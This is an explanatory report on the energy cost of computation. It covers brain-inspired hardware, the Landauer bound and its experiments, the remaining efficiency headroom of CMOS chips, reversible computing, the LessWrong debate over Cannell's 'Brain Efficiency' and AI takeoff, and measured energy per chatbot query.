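Chiel and colleagues, who are neuroscientists and engineers, expect large savings from copying more of the brain's features. They suggest sparser connections, less frequent signals and an equivalent of neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that quiets circuits a task doesn't need. They concede that most of these features would bring minimal benefit on current GPUs and TPUs, so they want investment in hardware designed for them.

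One of their arguments is that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons in a GPU, but only in proportion to that number in the brain. This is true of a network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, because doubling the neurons quadruples the connections, though the energy per connection stays the same. Many leading language models already avoid some of this growth by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. As conventional designs adopt the brain's methods that are easier to copy, neuromorphic chips have less room to improve on them.

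Chip companies are already making arithmetic more efficient as fast as they can, so Olin-Ammentorp thinks brain-inspired research can contribute more through cheap, dense memory and through continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training.

The batching example in the previous section supports his point about memory, at least for machines with one user. An H100 handling a single request used 3.76 joules per token, of which only 0.02 went to arithmetic, so eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would have saved less than 1%. With 100 users, it would have saved over a third. More efficient arithmetic is therefore still useful in a data centre, but it would save little energy in a robot.

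NorthPole's kind of memory is too bulky to solve the problem. Each chip has 192 megabytes for parameters and working data, so storing even the low estimate of the brain's capacity would take about 307,000 chips. If they drew as much power per card as DeBole and colleagues' whole system, including servers and fans, the total would be around 37 megawatts. Olin-Ammentorp favours flash memory, the kind in phones and memory sticks, because manufacturers can stack it in many layers. Flash wears out after a limited number of rewrites, so he would use it for a model's long-term knowledge and store recent experience in memory that can be rewritten constantly.

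Continual learning is harder, because a neural network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before. The brain seems to avoid this partly by replaying recent experiences during sleep and by changing only the synapses involved. Olin-Ammentorp doesn't want continual learning everywhere, because malicious users could undo a public chatbot's safety training if it kept learning from them.

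## What limit does physics set on the energy cost of computing?

Computers constantly erase information, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat that erasing each bit must release. This minimum, called the Landauer bound, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, and it applies whether a computer is made of neurons, silicon or anything else. Today's chips use at least ten thousand times as much energy each time a transistor switches, mainly because they have to be fast and reliable and send signals along wires.

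### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this limit in 1961. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 1 whatever it held before, which reduces the two possible states to one.

Physicists describe this range of possibilities by its entropy, k ln W. Here W is the number of equally likely states, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure reduces the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it as heat. An amount of heat Q entering surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so

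Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 310 kelvin, the temperature of the human body, erasing one bit releases at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing a terabyte would release at least about 24 billionths of a joule.

Ordinary logic also loses information. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a chip, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the inputs can't be recovered from it.

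Gathering information has no such minimum energy requirement. In 1871 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that watches gas molecules and opens a tiny door to collect the fast ones on one side. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine, apparently with no energy input. Some physicists thought the demon must use energy to observe the molecules. But as Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki recount in *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025), Charles Bennett showed that measuring and remembering need not release heat in principle. The demon must release heat only when it clears its memory.

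### Testing the bound with a glass bead

The bound went untested for about 50 years because the heat involved is so small. *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) describes a test using a glass bead two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser that switched rapidly between two points gave the bead two resting places, separated by an energy barrier. The left one stood for 0 and the right for 1.

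To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, pushed the bead to the right by moving the water around it, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a fast camera and used its movement and the force on it to calculate the heat released, usually averaging over more than 600 cycles.

Quick erasures released more heat than the bound. As the cycles grew longer, up to tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards the bound, with the excess roughly inversely proportional to the time taken. Random collisions with water molecules meant that a single erasure sometimes released less heat than the bound, but the average stayed above it.

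The bead ended up on the correct side at most about 95% of the time, so the erasures were incomplete, which lowers the minimum energy required. By Bérut and colleagues' formula, the minimum at a 90% success rate is 0.37 kT, about half the 0.69 kT required for complete erasure. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) later confirmed the 0.69 kT bound with a more precise method.

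An experiment described in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) erased a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy, by giving the particle that stored the bit two resting places, one roomier than the other. This is consistent with Landauer's reasoning. A particle with more room to move has more entropy, so erasing the bit by putting the particle in the roomier place reduces its entropy by less than k ln 2.

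None of these experimental setups is an efficient computer. The laser in the 2012 experiment delivered at least 15 milliwatts, so in a 25-second cycle it used about 10^20 times as much energy as the heat being measured.

### How many bits the brain can erase

At 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This calculation uses a temperature of 310 kelvin, even for a person in a cold room, because the brain gives off its heat to the blood and skull. The true maximum is lower, since the brain uses much of its energy to maintain its cells.

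Carlsmith's fourth method of estimating how much computing would match the brain, the limit method, uses this figure to try to find a ceiling on the FLOP/s required. The ceiling would be simple to calculate if the brain performed ordinary FLOPs. An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one of the same length, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. Real multiplier circuits also erase intermediate results. In the most efficient design Carlsmith cites, multiplying two n-bit numbers erases 8n² bits.

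| What one operation erases | Bits | Most operations per second on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| A single bit | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| One 4-bit input | 4 | 2 × 10^21 |
| One 8-bit input | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Everything in a 4-bit multiplier | 128 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Everything in an 8-bit multiplier | 512 | 1 × 10^19 |

The brain may not perform FLOPs at all, so Carlsmith has to assume that a computer needs at most one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That would hold if every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and a computer can imitate that step with one FLOP.

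He finds both conditions plausible. Jess Riedel, one of the experts he consulted, pointed out that perception discards enormous amounts of information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but the brain may only need to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or right. Jared Kaplan expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation.

Carlsmith still doesn't consider the method conclusive, because any computation can in principle run in steps that erase nothing. Multiplying two prime numbers, for example, loses no information, since the product has only one pair of prime factors. Recovering those factors from the product also loses no information, yet it can take an enormous number of FLOPs. If the brain computed this way, its erasures would be a poor measure of how much computing it did.

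The brain's known parts waste a lot of energy, which is the best reason to doubt that it computes near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. One nerve impulse in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, and Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so that would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that this argument barely uses Landauer's principle. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing information, thought some processes in the brain might still waste almost no energy.

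Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This upper bound is loose, at 70,000 times the top of the range he gets from counting synaptic events.

### Why real devices stay far above the bound

A device that used only kT ln 2 to store a bit would soon lose it, because random thermal motion has about that much energy. In the bead experiment, a barrier of 8 kT kept the bead on one side for about 3,000 seconds on average. Each extra kT of barrier multiplies that time by e, about 2.7.

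A transistor needs a much higher barrier because it has far more chances to fail. Suppose thermal motion has a chance to flip each transistor every trillionth of a second. Limiting a chip with 80 billion transistors to one accidental flip in ten years would then require a barrier of about 72 kT, roughly 100 times the Landauer bound. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, likewise estimate that reliability adds one to two orders of magnitude.

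Computing faster also uses more energy. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to the power supply, which turns half the energy drawn into heat. The other half becomes heat when the chip drains the wire. Charging the wire gradually would waste less energy, just as slower erasures did with the bead, but the chip would run more slowly.

Charging a chip's wires takes far more energy than the bound. One micrometre of wire at 0.7 volts stores about 5 × 10^-17 joules, or 16,000 times the bound. Sending a bit across a chip takes 6 × 10^-13 joules by Ho and colleagues' figures, about 200 million times the bound. Smaller transistors help by shortening the wires between them, but the energy per micrometre at a given voltage has barely changed since at least 2007.

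Dividing the H100's 700 W among its transistors gives a rough estimate of the total gap. If a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switch each cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second, each switch uses about 5 × 10^-17 joules, again about 16,000 times the bound. Other estimates of the gap vary widely, probably because "one operation" can mean a single transistor or a whole logic circuit. Bérut and colleagues gave a factor of about 1,000 in 2012 and cited predictions that chips would reach the bound within a couple of decades. Yanagida and colleagues gave a factor of 100,000 to 1 million.

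*Comparing The Intrinsic Hardware Efficiency Of The Human Brain* (Widjaja, 2023) gives a much lower figure of 10^-19 joules per bit for modern computers. This can't be right for a chip like the H100, because its transistors would then use only about 1.5 W in total.

### How much room conventional chips have left

Almost all chips use CMOS, a technology in which transistors switch by gaining or losing electric charge. To estimate how efficient CMOS could become, Ho and colleagues added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They left out leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, because they expected it to be negligible in the best designs.

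The estimate assumes 4-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during each operation. Real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic, so the number switched per operation could be as high as 3,000.

| Input | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch, joules | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
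| Wire charged per switch, nanometres | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wire capacitance, farads per metre | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transistor energy per operation, joules | 9 × 10^-19 | 3 × 10^-15 |
| Wire energy per operation, joules | 8 × 10^-20 | 4 × 10^-14 |

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency for each combination. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare the mean with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, they divided it by 16, because a multiplier's work grows with the square of the number of bits. The result implied that efficiency could improve about 207-fold over the H100.

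A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency. At that rate, chips would reach the limit around 2043, counting from the H100's release in 2022. If efficiency doubles every two years, as Rahman found for leading AI chips, they would reach it around 2037. Allowing one standard deviation either way widens the range to 2033–2049.

Newer chips seem no closer to the limit than this. At 1,800 W, Rubin's peak 4-bit efficiency is about 1/250 of the limit. Rubin does slightly fewer 4-bit operations per joule than Ho and colleagues' conversion implies for the H100, so real chips seem to gain less efficiency from shorter numbers than the conversion assumes. With 16-bit numbers, the gap has shrunk to about 130-fold.

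Chip manufacturing is still improving too. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's latest experimental process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. That is only about 11% a year, so reaching the limit by the 2040s would also take better chip designs.

The limit may be optimistic for real workloads because it includes only the wires around the arithmetic circuits. An H100 uses 47 picojoules to fetch one 4-bit parameter from memory, which is more than 200,000 times the energy of one operation at the limit.

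Ho and colleagues also excluded analog chips, computing inside memory and optical links between circuits. Any of these could change the answer, as could circuits that recover their energy.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument applies only to steps that lose information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its outputs. An ordinary adder turns 7 and 5 into 12 and discards both inputs. A reversible adder outputs 12 and 5, which is enough to recover the 7.

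The extra numbers soon fill the memory, and erasing them would release the heat after all. A reversible computer instead copies its answer into blank memory and runs the calculation backwards, which returns everything else to its starting state. Carlsmith's understanding is that this multiplies the running time and circuit size by only a modest factor.

Experimental evidence supports Landauer's principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a 2012 test in which Orlov and colleagues moved charge through a resistor without erasing any information and released much less energy than kT ln 2.

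The most advanced recent attempt at practical reversible computing is Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing. It combines reversible logic with voltages that rise and fall gradually. A circuit called a resonator recovers energy from the logic and reuses it in the next cycle. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic was deliberately simple, consisting of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row.

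Vaire's Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same calculations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. The company had earlier claimed savings of 50%, as Kahn reported in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (2025). The figures may differ because they cover different parts of the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If these factors are the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River used, the savings are 29% and 44%.

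These savings come from recovering the energy used to charge the circuits. The heat from erasing bits is negligible in such a chip, which still uses thousands of times more energy than the bound. A 30% saving is a very early step toward Vaire's goal of a processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one.

Slowness is the main drawback. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy used by a factor of four. This appears to mean energy per second, so each operation would use half as much energy. Two slow chips could then do the work of one fast chip on half the power, but the customer would have to buy twice as many chips.

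Cooling a computer also lowers the bound, because kT ln 2 is proportional to temperature. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that can flip using an estimated five times the bound at -269°C. At that temperature, the bound is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 71 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the chip into a room-temperature environment. Including the joule used by the chip, the total is about 72 joules, which exactly cancels the gain, and real refrigerators need more work.

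### One scale in joules

The table shows the Landauer bound, chips and the brain on a single scale, but its rows do not represent equal amounts of work. Sharma, who compares the brain's operations per joule with the bound, warns that the bound applies to a change in a single bit, while one FLOP involves many such changes.

| Step | Joules | Multiple of the bound | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|
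| Erasing one bit at 310 K | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 | Heat of erasure only |
| 4-bit multiplication at the bound | 4 × 10^-19 | 128 | 128 erasures |
| One transistor switch in an H100 | 5 × 10^-17 | 16,000 | An equal share of the chip's power |
| 4-bit operation at the CMOS limit | 2 × 10^-16 | 70,000 | Transistors and nearby wires |
| 4-bit operation on Rubin, 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^-13 | 40 million | The chip and its memory |
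| One synaptic event | 3 × 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-13 | 10 to 100 million | A share of the brain's whole 20 W |
| One nerve impulse in the cortex | 4 × 10^-11 to 4 × 10^-10 | 14 to 140 billion | ATP used for the impulse |

The two brain figures are reasonably consistent. Carlsmith's middle value for an impulse, 6 × 10^10 kT, is about 2.6 × 10^-10 joules. Dividing this among 6,000 synapses gives about 4 × 10^-14 joules each, which is within the range for a synaptic event. Widjaja's much lower figure for an impulse, 10^-14 to 10^-13 joules, includes only the electrical energy of the voltage change.

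A synaptic event uses 140 to 1,400 times as much energy as an operation would at the CMOS limit. If each event counts as only two operations, conventional chips could therefore become far more efficient than the brain before reaching that limit.

If the brain does more computing than that, the advantage shrinks. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain achieves 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, and the CMOS limit is still about 94 times higher. But the highest estimate for the brain, 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, is almost the same as the CMOS limit. If that estimate is right, chips would need to recover the energy they use, or abandon conventional digital logic in some other way, to be much more efficient than the brain.

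## Is the brain already close to the practical limit?

Jacob Cannell (2022), who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain uses no more than about ten times the least energy possible for a conventional computer of its size, meaning one that erases information as it works, as brains and today's AI chips do. If he is right, AI hardware will have little efficiency left to gain once it matches the brain, and a sudden leap from human-level to vastly superhuman AI is less likely.

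The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. One reader, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, thought it important and was puzzled that so few people had discussed it. His post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) started a long technical argument, in which Cannell answered many of the critics.

### One unit of energy per nanometre

Cannell begins with wiring, which makes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron carrying a signal at one volt. Each tile loses the energy representing a bit when it passes the bit to the next tile. He puts that energy at 0.1 electronvolts (eV) for an unreliable signal and 1 eV for a reliable one. One eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, about 50 times the Landauer bound. He argues that a bit erased at the bound would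 be wrong half the time.

A millimetre contains a million tiles, so by Cannell's rounded figures, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules) if done reliably and about 10 fJ if not. Wires on real chips use similar amounts, which he considers strong support for the model.

For the brain, he assumes that each fibre carries an average of 10 bits a second. His result implies about a million kilometres of fibres, or 10^18 nanometres:

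10 bits per second × 10^18 nm × 10^-19 joules per bit per nm = 1 W.

Less reliable signals would need about 0.1 W.

### A hundred thousand carriers per multiplication

Cannell treats each synaptic event as roughly one analog multiplication. The signal consists of charged particles crossing a membrane. When about N particles cross, the number varies randomly by about √N, so a receiver can distinguish only about √N levels. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which requires 256², or about 66,000 particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000.

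At about 0.1 eV per particle, 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second need 0.1 to 1 W. Adding the wiring gives a minimum of 0.2 to 2 W for the whole brain. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 W, which is 5 to 50 times this minimum, so "within an order of magnitude" holds only at the low end of his range. With the more usual figure of 20 W, the ratio is 10 to 100.

He also checks the result against GPUs. He estimates that a 2021 GPU did about as many low-precision operations per second as the brain, using 300 W, and that its energy use was 10 to 100 times above its own practical limit. A brain doing the same work on 10 W, a thirtieth of the power, would then be close to that limit. This check depends on how many operations the brain performs, which is the least certain number in the comparison.

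### Moving a bit has no minimum price

The wire formula doesn't follow from Landauer's principle, which concerns erasing bits, not moving them. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil (2023), a pseudonymous LessWrong author, made this objection in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

Cannell's tiles use energy because each tile erases its old value when a new one arrives. Steven Byrnes (2023), who has a doctorate in physics, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why a real wire doesn't work like this. If a chip takes a ten-billionth of a second to raise the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the signal travels so fast that the whole wire rises together. Neighbouring stretches of wire never hold different values, so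 none has to overwrite another.

The energy goes into charging the wire. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* calculated that charging a typical chip wire to 1 volt takes about 70 fJ per millimetre, close to Cannell's figure of 100 fJ. Cannell thought the match was unlikely to be a coincidence. But charging energy falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it is about 0.7 fJ per millimetre, while Cannell's formula gives 10 fJ.

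Cannell replied that charge comes in whole electrons, so the voltage on each tile can't fall indefinitely. The commenter answered that one electron's charge can spread along a much longer stretch of wire. Cannell accepted this but expected longer stretches to need higher voltages to work reliably.

Ordinary cables already use less energy than the supposed minimum. Another commenter pointed out that an Ethernet cable can carry 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. At 5 watts, that is 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, including the energy used by the electronics that send the signal.

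A contributor called spxtr went further by calculating the loss in a thick coaxial cable, and Gietelink Oldenziel reproduced the calculation in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). A 1-watt signal loses about 0.9 watts as heat over 100 metres. In theory the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is just over 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. No practical receiver could read such a dense signal, but a true physical minimum would have to hold for an ideal receiver too.

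Byrnes gave a different reason why chips use so much energy on wires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in the wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires can consume up to a million times more energy than the signal requires. Tiny converters that raised the voltage just before each transistor could save much of that energy, as could mechanical switches that respond to lower voltages. Byrnes thinks these ideas are physically sound but doubts that chip makers will make them work at scale soon.

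Another contributor checked the engineering papers that Cannell cited for the tile model. In those papers, the energy per tile comes from copying a switch's output to about four other switches in a very densely packed device. For long wires, the engineers used the same charging formula as Byrnes.

### How Cannell restated the claim

Replying to Byrnes, Cannell said he regretted calling the wire limit "fundamental" and described it instead as a tradeoff between size, speed and energy. Thick cables and light beams use less energy per bit, but they are too bulky for the short connections in a chip or a brain. He added that thin nerve fibres use about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, and that fibres with thick insulation use about 20 times less, much like coaxial cable. Evolution and engineering produced similar figures with very different materials, so he thought the tradeoff must be hard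 to avoid.

That version is more plausible, but it no longer gives a minimum for the brain. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* estimated that replacing the salty fluid inside insulated nerve fibres with copper would cut the energy per signal about 12-fold, because copper conducts so much better that the core could be far thinner, though it would also poison the cells. Cannell replied that changing the material makes no difference when the brain is already near the limit, but this assumes the formula in dispute.

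Cannell and DaemonicSigil also disagreed about Cannell's figure of 1 eV for reliable erasure. When an ordinary chip erases a bit, it loses all the energy that represents the bit. In *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), DaemonicSigil calculated that a machine could recover most of this energy and still erase reliably, releasing heat close to the Landauer bound. Cannell objected that the calculation averages over many bits and doesn't show how to erase one particular bit reliably. The glass bead experiment favours DaemonicSigil on the principle, since slow erasures approached the bound, although about one in twenty failed. Cannell's figure is still reasonable for chips that don't recover energy.

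### The choice of eight bits

The minimum power in the synapse calculation depends almost entirely on the assumed precision, because each extra bit takes four times as many particles. The table applies Cannell's method to other precisions, at 0.1 eV per particle.

| Precision of a synapse | Particles per event | Minimum power at 10^14 events per second | Minimum power at 10^15 events per second |
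|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 bits | 700 | 0.001 W | 0.01 W |
| 6 bits | 4,100 | 0.007 W | 0.07 W |
| 8 bits | 66,000 | 0.1 W | 1 W |
| 10 bits | 1 million | 1.7 W | 17 W |

If the brain's synapses store 4.7 bits, as measured, they would use thousands of times their minimum energy, while at 10 bits they could already be at the minimum. Cannell knew of the measurement, which he rounded to 5 bits, but he chose 8 partly because research on artificial networks suggested they need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn. He added that synapses vary in size and that the most precise ones dominate the average energy. That is true, but the result then depends on how many synapses are that precise. If only a tenth are, the minimum falls to roughly a tenth of his figure.

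Cannell also noted that about 100,000 charged particles cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event. A synapse could reach 8-bit precision with that many, but it might also be wasting most of them.

One commenter in the prize thread found the whole conclusion hard to believe for a similar reason. A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike, thousands of ions then enter the receiving cell, and the cells have to pump everything back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do all that.

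DaemonicSigil objected that computers don't have to multiply in analog form, and estimated that the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase both inputs, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog version. That estimate is too low, because an efficient 8-bit multiplier erases 512 bits, not 16, but the minimum for 512 bits is still only about 10 eV. Cannell again replied that real circuits need about 1 eV for each switch and several times more for the wires between them.

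Cannell and DaemonicSigil were each right about a different limit. Cannell's numbers describe roughly what a small, fairly fast machine built from known parts might achieve, while DaemonicSigil's describe what physics permits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel, whom Carlsmith consulted, had already said that the brain's computation was very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. Riedel gave the example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

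Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated the efficiency limit of CMOS chips. Cannell paid part of the prize money. The prizes were for new technical arguments, which Gietelink Oldenziel judged as a layman, so they don't settle who was right. But he had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, and he came away thinking the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still found much of what Cannell wrote about design tradeoffs sensible.

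### From an efficient brain to a slow takeoff

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cannell reasons that if the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, engineers who had matched it could still make their hardware a million times more efficient. That might take two decades at past rates, but AI systems that improved their own hardware could do it much faster. If the brain is near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, and takeoff will be slower.

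Cannell later used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had estimated that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. As DaemonicSigil and others pointed out, Yudkowsky may have meant the limit for any possible machine. Cannell is probably closer for conventional chips. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the estimated limit for CMOS chips is about 94 times the brain's efficiency. But estimates of how many operations the brain performs are so uncertain that the room for improvement could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 10,000-fold.

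Even if the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency, AI could still become far more capable, because engineers can use more power. A gigawatt data centre as efficient as a 20-watt brain could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. One commenter in the prize thread accepted nearly all of Cannell's technical claims but thought they fell far short of supporting his conclusion about takeoff.

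Another reader compared brains to birds. Birds fly very efficiently, but a plane burning cheap fuel crosses the Atlantic much faster. The brain evolved when food was scarce and cooling was difficult, so it had to save energy in ways that a machine plugged into the grid doesn't have to.

Cannell largely agreed about planes. He said human technology beats evolution because engineers don't have to build everything from self-replicating cells and locally available materials. Jet engines and chips both depend on rare materials and energy-intensive manufacturing, but in return they can run at much higher power. Here Cannell conceded the main point, since a machine that can use more power can outperform a brain without being more efficient.

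He also agreed that energy probably wouldn't be the main constraint on the first human-level AI. In 2022 he estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model on about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy, if anyone knew how to build the model. He expected energy to matter at a larger scale. He calculated that 5 terawatts, which he took to be more than the world produced, would support only 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each. A commenter replied that even a few million of them, thinking a thousand times faster than people, would transform the world.

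### Efficient synapses and inefficient thoughts

Better software could also speed up takeoff without changing the hardware. Efficient synapses can perform a wasteful calculation, just as an efficient chip can run a badly written program. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* pointed to John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for the speed and range of his thinking, whose brain presumably used about as much power as anyone else's. If people with similar brains differ so much in what they achieve, typical human thinking is probably far from the best the same hardware could do. Cannell attributed such differences to small variations in people's brains combined with very different experience.

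His main evidence for efficient algorithms comes from vision. People recognise objects in as little as a tenth of a second, and he assumes each step takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only a dozen or so steps. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop features like those in the first stage of the visual cortex. He takes this as a sign that evolution and engineering have reached nearly the same solution.

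One critic replied that evolution could only find algorithms that suit slow hardware. At 10 milliseconds a step, a method that took 1,000 sequential steps would need ten seconds to recognise a predator. A chip could finish those steps in microseconds, so an algorithm too slow for an animal might be excellent for a machine. Artificial networks are weak evidence against this, because their designers borrowed ideas from the brain. Cannell countered that researchers had tried many other approaches and that evolution had found near-optimal solutions wherever he could measure them.

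Vision is also an unusually favourable case, since animals have relied on it for hundreds of millions of years. Cannell excludes recently invented skills such as multiplying large numbers, at which brains are inefficient. Much of what would make AI transformative, including programming and scientific research, is recent too.

Cannell's account of what was missing in 2022 further weakens the case for a slow takeoff. He thought an efficient brain was a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because a brain near its limits can't be doing much more computing than existing GPUs. In his view, researchers had the hardware but didn't yet know the right algorithms. If so, an advance in algorithms could spread as fast as people can install new software, and hardware limits would restrain takeoff only after that advance had taken effect.

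Cannell argued that speed would face limits too. A single GPU could do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized model but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. A company would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs to hold one model, and those GPUs could more easily run 1,000 copies at human speed than one copy at 1,000 times human speed. This limits chips that keep their memory separate, but many copies working in parallel are also powerful. In the exchange with DaemonicSigil's readers, Cannell called speed probably the biggest advantage of digital minds, and he expected smooth but "crazy transformative" progress leading to a singularity around 2048.

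His disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore narrower than the essay suggests. He was mainly arguing against an AI that rewrites its own code on existing hardware and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days, with help from nanotechnology. The limits of conventional chips are evidence against an overnight millionfold gain in hardware efficiency, but they don't rule out a rapid gain in capability from better algorithms, more chips or more electricity.

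Efficiency matters more for machines that can't draw on a large power supply. Cannell gave the example of robots, which have to carry their own energy. A humanoid robot that used 1 kilowatt for computation would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours even if it never moved, while a 20-watt brain could run on the same battery for about four days.

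## How much energy does an AI answer or agent task use?

The energy a task takes depends on the chip's efficiency, the length of the text the model reads and writes, and the number of users sharing the chip. A short answer from a large chatbot uses about 0.3 Wh, and an answer that involves long reasoning uses several Wh. An agent, which is a model that works through many steps and calls tools along the way, can use hundreds of Wh on a coding job.

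### Google's 0.24 watt-hours

The most complete measurement comes from Google, which metered the machines that run its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Accelerators accounted for 58% of that energy, ordinary processors and memory for 25%, idle spare machines for 10%, and cooling and power losses for 8%. The figure excludes training, outside networks and the user's own device.

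Counting only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average for one model. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that figure, and took the average of the model that answered the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a few very demanding prompts would have distorted an ordinary average. The median is therefore a fair guide to the energy used by an everyday question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would probably understate Google's total.

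### Estimates for other chatbots

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how OpenAI got the number or what it included.

Researchers at Microsoft got a similar figure without access to either company's data. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, started from the power and speed of a busy server running open models with more than 200 billion parameters. A server with eight H100s draws about 7 kilowatts in use, or roughly 8.6 kilowatts with cooling and electrical losses. If it writes 2,300 tokens a second for all its users together, a 300-token answer takes

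8,600 watts × 300 tokens ÷ 2,300 tokens per second = 1,120 joules, or 0.31 Wh.

That matches their median for a standard query. Half of their simulated queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

The average energy per query is much higher than the median. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion standard queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each. Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for networks, spare machines and periods of low demand, and the rest comes from the minority of long answers.

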